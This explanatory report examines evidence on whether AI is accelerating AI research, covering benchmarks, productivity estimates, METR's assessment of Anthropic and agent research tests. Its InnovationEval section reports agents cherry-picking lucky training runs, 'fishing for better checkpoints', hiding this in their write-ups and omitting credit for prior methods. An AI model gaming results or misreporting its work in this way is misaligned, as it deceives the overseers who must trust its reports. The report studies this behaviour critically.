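METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the analysis to other domains, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential growth in these domains but very different horizons, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

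The gap may be very large in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's data with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for AI on their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, compared with roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

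Naam considers several objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. This could greatly affect results at an 80% threshold, because even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon if more than a fifth of requests of every length were impossible. Naam's ratios are better evidence that tidy and real tasks differ than of exactly how much they differ.

The Remote Labor Index is stronger evidence of transfer. Researchers at the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety collected hundreds of paid projects that people had completed on freelancing platforms. Slashdot's *AI Fails at Most Remote Work, Researchers Find* lists 3D product animations, music transcription and web games among them. The researchers gave the same projects to AI agents, and a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work.

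When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%, according to Jones (2025), *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. The Daily Beast reported that agents produced poor-quality work on about half of the projects and failed to complete about a third. In mid-2026 the best result was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* had reported 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for the new model.

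Tuning models to tidy tests is a poor explanation for such a rise, because the projects cover many trades and no simple program can score them. Even so, Fable 5.2 failed more than half of them, and they don't test whether an agent can decide what is worth making, because the client has already decided that. The rise may also look more sudden than the improvement behind it, since a client accepts or rejects the whole project. If a project has ten independent requirements, an agent that meets each one 65% of the time will meet all ten about 1% of the time. Raising the rate for each requirement to 82% raises the rate for all ten to about 14%.

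AI agents can meet many of a task's requirements and still produce work that an employer wouldn't accept. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks based on Epoch's own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. They graded the results against the requirements they would set for a human employee. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on open-ended tasks. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer had made a simple one.

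A second round in November included two newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, a serious weakness in an agent that must decide when its work is finished.

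No model passed any of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch chose them. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. They also caution that scoring 65% on the rubric doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may be meeting the easier requirements first.

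### Uneven gains

If general ability is growing, one would expect a better model to improve at many unrelated things at once. Anthropic's results for two successive models fit that expectation, though the gains vary widely:

| Kind of work | Benchmark | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling simulated robots | RoboDojo Sim | 27.6% | 64.9% |
| Reading charts | Chartography | 44.8% | 73.4% |
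| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Programming | FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 49.1% |
| Questions from many academic fields | Humanity's Last Exam | 65.6% | 74.2% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.1 | 83.5% | 89.3% |

Better general reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could separate training for each kind of work. The benchmarks also have different ceilings and scoring rules, so a 37-point gain on the robotics benchmark and a six-point gain on another don't show that the model improved six times as much at robotics.

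Even the best models remain weak in some professional work. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual computer tasks. Mollick writes that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

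A single score can hide these differences. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, despite their 17-point gap on Epoch's own work. The index's separate scores for mathematics and programming also rank models differently. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in programming, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.

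### Model or scaffold?

A fair comparison also has to establish how much of an agent's improvement comes from its model, because developers often change the model and scaffold together. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026, according to Clark. The first result came from o1 in one scaffold and the second from Gemini 3 in another that included search. OpenAI similarly credits a 1.9-fold increase in the speed of web tasks to the combination of GPT-6 Astra and an updated scaffold.

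Some comparisons give only the newer model extra help. The software vendor MindStudio notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning, with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. OpenAI's chart showed this result beside scores from older models tested under less favourable conditions. The adapter may be a reasonable part of a product, but the difference between the scores doesn't measure the improvement in the model.

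METR tries to give each model a suitable scaffold, choosing one after trials on a small set of practice tasks. This reduces the risk of underrating a model, but the resulting horizons describe the model and scaffold together. Some evidence suggests that the results don't depend heavily on METR's own software. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger task set and new infrastructure, the results generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

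Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's would take at least four runs, with the old and new models each tested in the old and new scaffolds. Suppose the old model scores 20% in the old scaffold and 30% in the new one, while the new model scores 40% and 70%. The new model adds 20 points in the old scaffold but 40 in the new one, so there is no single correct share of the total 50-point gain to credit to the model.

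Results from games suggest that models and tools do interact in this way. In Anthropic's tests on the card game Slay the Spire, being able to keep notes in files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's. Earlier Claude models needed a complex scaffold to play Pokémon games, but Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, without maps or other navigation aids.

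## Does AI-written code make AI research faster?

Coding agents are a step towards recursive self-improvement if they help AI companies build better models sooner. The figures people quote most often don't measure that. They measure how much code the agents write, which is several steps away from how fast models improve:

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can rise without the next one |
|---|---|---|
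| Share of code written by AI | The proportion of new code that a model wrote | Engineers may spend the time they save on checking the model's work |
| Output per engineer | The amount of code each engineer adds | The extra code may be long-winded, or may do little for research |
| Speed of research | How quickly researchers test ideas and find better methods | Models also improve through larger training runs, which may grow no faster than before |
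| Rate of improvement of models | How quickly new models gain ability | Nothing follows it here, but it can rise without any help from AI |

Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day lets a model write 80 of them and spends the time saved on checking. AI's share of the code rises from zero to 80%, but output stays the same. If the engineer instead keeps writing 100 lines and the model adds another 400, AI's share is also 80%, but output rises fivefold.

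### Code and output

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the first two quantities. Before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. By May 2026 the share was over 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of Google's new code. These percentages are hard to compare because companies can differ in how they count a line that a model drafts and an engineer edits.

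Output per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code, not just suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 engineers were merging eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts measure quantity and not quality. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

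Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work, but Anthropic would not have assigned anyone to it, so the fixes didn't save four years of labour.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked research staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer among 130 people was about four times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. The survey was an opt-in Slack poll, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond, and it offered only a fixed set of answers. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample,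 coarse answer options and framing.

### The bottleneck sum

Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it back. If coding takes up a fraction p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or 1.78, times as fast. With coding at half the work, the project can never become more than twice as fast, however fast coding becomes. The result depends heavily on p, coding's share of the work. If coding were 80% of the work, an eightfold speed-up in coding would make the project 3.3 times as fast, and if it were 20%, only 1.2 times.

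The calculation assumes that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, but researchers may change what they do when code takes little time to write. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a researcher at Anthropic said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas.

### What eight times the code implies

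Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be if they produce eight times as much code. The simplest version uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is the value of a researcher's output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of everything else, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and C grows eightfold while N stays the same, Y rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This is higher than 1.78 because extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

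Nobody knows how well code can replace other research work, so Kwa tried a range of values for the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 code can't replace other work at all, and higher values mean that it can do so more easily. The table shows what would have to be true at Anthropic for its engineers to produce eight times the code:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of the researcher |
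|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | n/a | n/a |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

The last column hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time on it, so only a huge speed-up per hour could explain eight times the code. That speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend more time on it, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The effects cancel most closely when code output rises about 7.4 times, so the result is steady partly because Anthropic's figure happens to be close to that.

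The bottleneck sum corresponds to σ = 0, which means that researchers need code and other work in fixed proportions. They would then have no use for more than twice as much code, but Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. Kwa concludes that the proportions are not fixed. Another possible explanation is that much of the new code adds little to research.

The second view is worth taking seriously because AI tends to write more lines for the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Kwa doubts that padding explains much more than that. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in mid-2026, and AI was already writing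 most of the code at the start of that period.

Concise code can also be unimportant. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to build extras they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Anthropic's average may include people who work on products, whose code doesn't necessarily help research. The formulas also assume that researchers divide their time sensibly, but some may write more code because agents have made it fun.

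Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks these objections together could defeat the argument. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic is producing roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives a speed-up of only 1.6. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, partly because the calculation counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

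### Feeling faster and being faster

Randomised trials could avoid many of these assumptions. From February to June 2025, METR randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of a set of tasks. The developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is weak evidence about present tools, because the developers were using models from the period of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour and a half, and some of them had little practice with AI. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still relevant, because much of the evidence about AI companies comes from asking their staff.

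METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but people increasingly refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this probably made the measured speed-up too low, since the people who benefit most from AI have the most reason to refuse to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Task times became hard to measure too, because some developers ran several agents at once and there was no obvious way to divide their time between tasks. METR decided that the data gave an unreliable signal and began redesigning the experiment.

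In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for value were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because people may use AI to quickly do tasks of little value. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. These estimates may be too high, because the first trial measured a slowdown at that time, although it studied different people.

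### From faster researchers to better models

Even researchers who do work faster have to wait for experiments to run, and experiments require computing power. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the speed of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If researchers work 2.83 times as fast with the same computing power, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research.

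Faster research must then lead to better models, which also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by 3 a year, while cheaper chips and higher spending multiply it by 3.75. If algorithms advanced twice as fast, they would multiply effective compute by 9 a year, and the total would be 33.75 instead of 11.25. Effective compute would then double 1.45 times as often as before, not twice as often.

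In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's staff survey. He thought the fourfold figure was very unlikely to be right, but estimated that a true fourfold speed-up of researchers would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic thought labour mattered much less. In April 2026 it estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require roughly ten times the gain its staff had reported, or about 40 times their output without AI. Depending on which estimate is right, the same survey result could mean that a doubling was close or very far off.

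### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees studied the company from the inside, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could decline requests, and METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

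The public part of the case rests on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind can follow progress after models reach the top of any single benchmark. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, counting unreleased models from the date most employees could use them. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
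|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× would not be surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Brinsa notes that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks. For example, a rise from 80% to 90% on a benchmark is a large gain if the tasks still unsolved at 80% are much harder than the others, and a small one if they aren't. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the estimate of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests.

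METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

The estimated acceleration also depends on when the change is assumed to begin, because a single unusually good model can look like a faster trend. When Anthropic fitted its own data in April 2026, the pace rose by a factor of 1.86 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5, but by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A reader, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth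 at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits quite well. The evidence for some lasting acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence that the pace has doubled.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the scores come from tasks a computer can mark right or wrong. Developers train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, so the scores can rise without improving the other abilities that self-improvement would need. METR made its estimate only for well-specified tasks and agrees that the link to wider ability is uncertain. Salvaggio's objection is a good reason not to read the result as a doubling of progress towards general intelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI speeds up research, because much of the code research needs is also easy to check.

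### How much of it is due to AI?

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than AI-written code. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. Anthropic said in April that the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview came from human research, without significant help from AI.

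METR agrees that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. It estimates that by October 2026 AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much credit AI deserved.

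Computing power for experiments matters as well as computing power for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more of it. Allowing for this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Greenblatt's formula shows roughly why. If labour and computing power for experiments grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the extra speed, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. But AI may also have contributed indirectly, since Anthropic might not have bought the extra computing power if AI hadn't given its researchers more experiments to run.

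In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much research labour must speed up. For better algorithms alone to double overall progress, they must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments depend equally on labour and computing power, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found first and each further gain takes more work.

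In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra notes that this is close to the calculated figure. The agreement is weak support, because METR considered the polls very loose evidence and the calculation could easily be off by a factor of two. Both figures are far above Kwa's estimate of 2.5, although that estimate was for the second quarter and covered only help with code.

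A fair comparison would require Anthropic to run the same projects with and without AI over the same months. METR could only compare the company with its own past, when it had fewer staff and less computing power. METR also saw other evidence about the cause of any speedup, but the public can't check it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and said it did so to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

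### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The version of Anthropic's safety policy that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for research sped up by AI. The company reaches it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and if the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

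Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). A private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

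METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

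That wording is compatible with METR's estimate because the two use different baselines. METR compared recent progress with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, which included a slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. If that pace was faster than METR's average, Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast by METR's measure and still not meet the policy's threshold for observed progress.

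## Can AI systems choose and carry out research of their own?

A company can speed up its research with AI while people still decide what to study. Full recursive self-improvement would require AI systems to make those decisions too. They would have to find worthwhile problems, think of possible solutions and recognise which ones worked.

### The stages of a research project

Research has roughly six stages: choosing a problem, forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. For example, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), which improved how developers train language models, started from a problem with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming. A model that writes a faulty program gets a low score, which doesn't show which part was wrong. The computer often also produces an error message, but the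 usual methods use only the score.

The researchers hypothesized that a model could learn more from each failure by using the error message. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has the model reread its attempt alongside that message. This changes the probabilities the model gives to each piece of the text, and training then moves its original predictions towards the better-informed ones. To test such an idea, researchers have to run the training, compare the results with existing methods, work out whether any difference is due to chance, and decide whether to refine the method or drop it. They usually repeat these steps many times.

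According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI testing body in November 2026, agents at AI companies now write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. With some detail from the companies' own reports, the division of labour looks roughly like this:

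| Stage | What AI systems do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Suggest directions when asked | Set the priorities |
| Forming a hypothesis | Propose their own ideas in some projects | Decide which ideas to pursue |
| Designing an experiment | Plan tests of an idea, sometimes without help | Usually fix the goal and the measure of success |
| Running it | Write the code, start the runs and repair what breaks | Step in on many of the longer tasks |
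| Interpreting it | Analyse the data and draft a write-up | Judge which results to trust |
| Deciding what is next | Choose the next step within a task | Decide whether to continue, scale up or stop |

These stages are hard to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how much text its researchers' agents produce for each type of work. Code was the largest category in January 2026. By August agents were producing more of every type, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text. This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents do little planning. Planning would be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it, because a decision about what to study may take one sentence and the code to study it thousands of lines.

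Anthropic reports that AI now leads 26% of its research and development while people only supervise, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German summary of a letter from the AI Security Institute to the British prime minister. But an agent can lead a project that a person picked, so people could still be choosing all the problems even if the share were much higher.

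Academic scientists ask AI to help them choose what to research. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The study comes from OpenAI, and messages alone can't show which suggestions led to good research.

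At least one AI system attempts every stage of research. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, which thinks of research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes a paper and reviews it. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the result shows that a system can complete every stage and produce a passable paper, but it is little evidence that the system can find something other researchers would want to build on.

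### Experiments with a fixed goal

Agents do best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure progress towards it. For example, each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

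A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast, but this comparison doesn't show how far a person could get with more time. Anthropic also warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect the same gain in real training runs. The comparison between models is more reliable because both started from the same code. It shows a large improvement at running and refining experiments, but it doesn't cover choosing the problem or the measure of success.

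Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project on AI safety. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this by having a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest useful result, or floor, is how well the weak model does on its own. The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Anthropic measured success by how much of the gap between them a method closed:

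share of gap closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would close half of the gap.

Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. In the example above, the researchers' method would have scored about 65% and the agents' about 79%.

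The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 worth of computing. Two people working ordinary weeks would have put in about 80 hours, roughly a tenth as much, so the contest is a poor test of who is better per hour. Still, being able to buy 800 hours of research for $18,000 is itself a reason to expect faster progress.

The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which is a bigger problem. Agents that can test hundreds of ideas against one score may find a method that suits that particular setting, as happens when developers tune a model to a benchmark. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules before the agents began. Finding a problem whose results can be scored between a clear floor and a clear ceiling is a substantial part of research.

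### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested more directly whether models can choose a good next step in research. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher took a wrong turn and later corrected it. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

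Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Each figure is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic selected these moments because the researcher had made a poor choice in each one, so the 64% figure does not show that the models generally make better decisions than researchers. Anthropic says the test is not a like-for-like comparison. It ran a second version on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result also eases the worry that the judge, itself a Claude model, simply favours other Claude models.

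Together, the two results give a rough idea of how often a model would win in ordinary work. Let q be the share of a researcher's decisions that are wrong turns, and suppose that the rest are strong moves. If the 20% figure holds for Mythos Preview, its overall share of wins is

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only if q is greater than about 0.68, so Mythos Preview would make the better choice more often than its human colleagues only if they went wrong more than about two times in three. Real decisions don't divide neatly into good and bad, but the calculation shows how much the selection matters. A model can still be useful if it makes the better choice much less often than its colleagues, because a researcher who asks for a second opinion and can recognise a better idea benefits whenever the model catches a bad decision.

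### InnovationEval

Epoch AI has tried to test the whole process at once. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, present early results from InnovationEval, in which agents try to discover a training method as good as one that human researchers recently found. The human method was SDPO. Epoch used two models that had never seen the paper on it, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and cut off their internet access so they couldn't look it up. Each got 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used for training, and a strong existing method to beat. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

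Neither system's method came close to matching SDPO's gain. Sol's achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to, and made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and left out improvements that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models nevertheless reported better results than they had achieved. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and used the ones that happened to score well. Training involves chance, so a useless method will sometimes beat the baseline. If scores have a standard deviation of one point between runs, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average, and reporting only that run will make chance look like a discovery.

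The models' reasoning showed that they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work they came from. Epoch could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Whatever the cause, a person would have to check every result, which reduces the benefit of handing the research to AI.

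Epoch's further tests showed that agents also had trouble carrying out an idea they already had. By the time Epoch finished the study, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

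This task gives very different feedback from the one in Anthropic's test, which may explain the apparent conflict with the 52-fold speed-up there. A model that is making code faster can time the code and see at once whether a change has helped. A new training method may take many GPU-hours to test, and the result is noisy. If one run took 100 GPU-hours, the whole budget would allow only 30 runs. An agent therefore has to choose its experiments carefully and persist with a good idea after early failures, which Fable 5.1 did not do.

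InnovationEval also has a selection effect, but it favors the humans, whereas Anthropic's favored the models by comparing them with people at their worst moments. Epoch compared models with the inventors of SDPO, a method that succeeded and that they thought worth publishing. Many research projects produce nothing comparable, and another group of researchers starting from the same baseline with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to match SDPO. A fair comparison would give several researchers and several agents the same open problem and budget, and count the failures on both sides.

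The results so far also come from a single paper. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and they plan to repeat the test with other discoveries. But the dishonest reporting is a problem regardless of the human success rate, because a system that can't be relied on to recognise or admit a negative result will base its next experiment on a false result.

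### OpenAI's research intern

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* recounts that in October 2025 Sam Altman predicted that OpenAI's systems would be able to do the work of a research intern by September 2026, and that a more capable automated researcher would follow by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The researcher planned for 2028 would be able to set its own research questions and would need less supervision (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The second goal therefore mainly adds the parts of research that people still do.

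According to figures OpenAI published alongside the announcement, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. By the end of November the figure was nearly six, according to ai-monitor. These figures measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, and eWeek cautions against reading them as the number of researchers the agents could replace. Running time counts towards the total whether or not it produces a useful result. Use is also very uneven, with the median researcher using a little over $600 worth of computing a day on agents and the heaviest tenth each using more than $7,000.

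OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common in exploratory research than in routine engineering, so the figures may describe routine engineering better.

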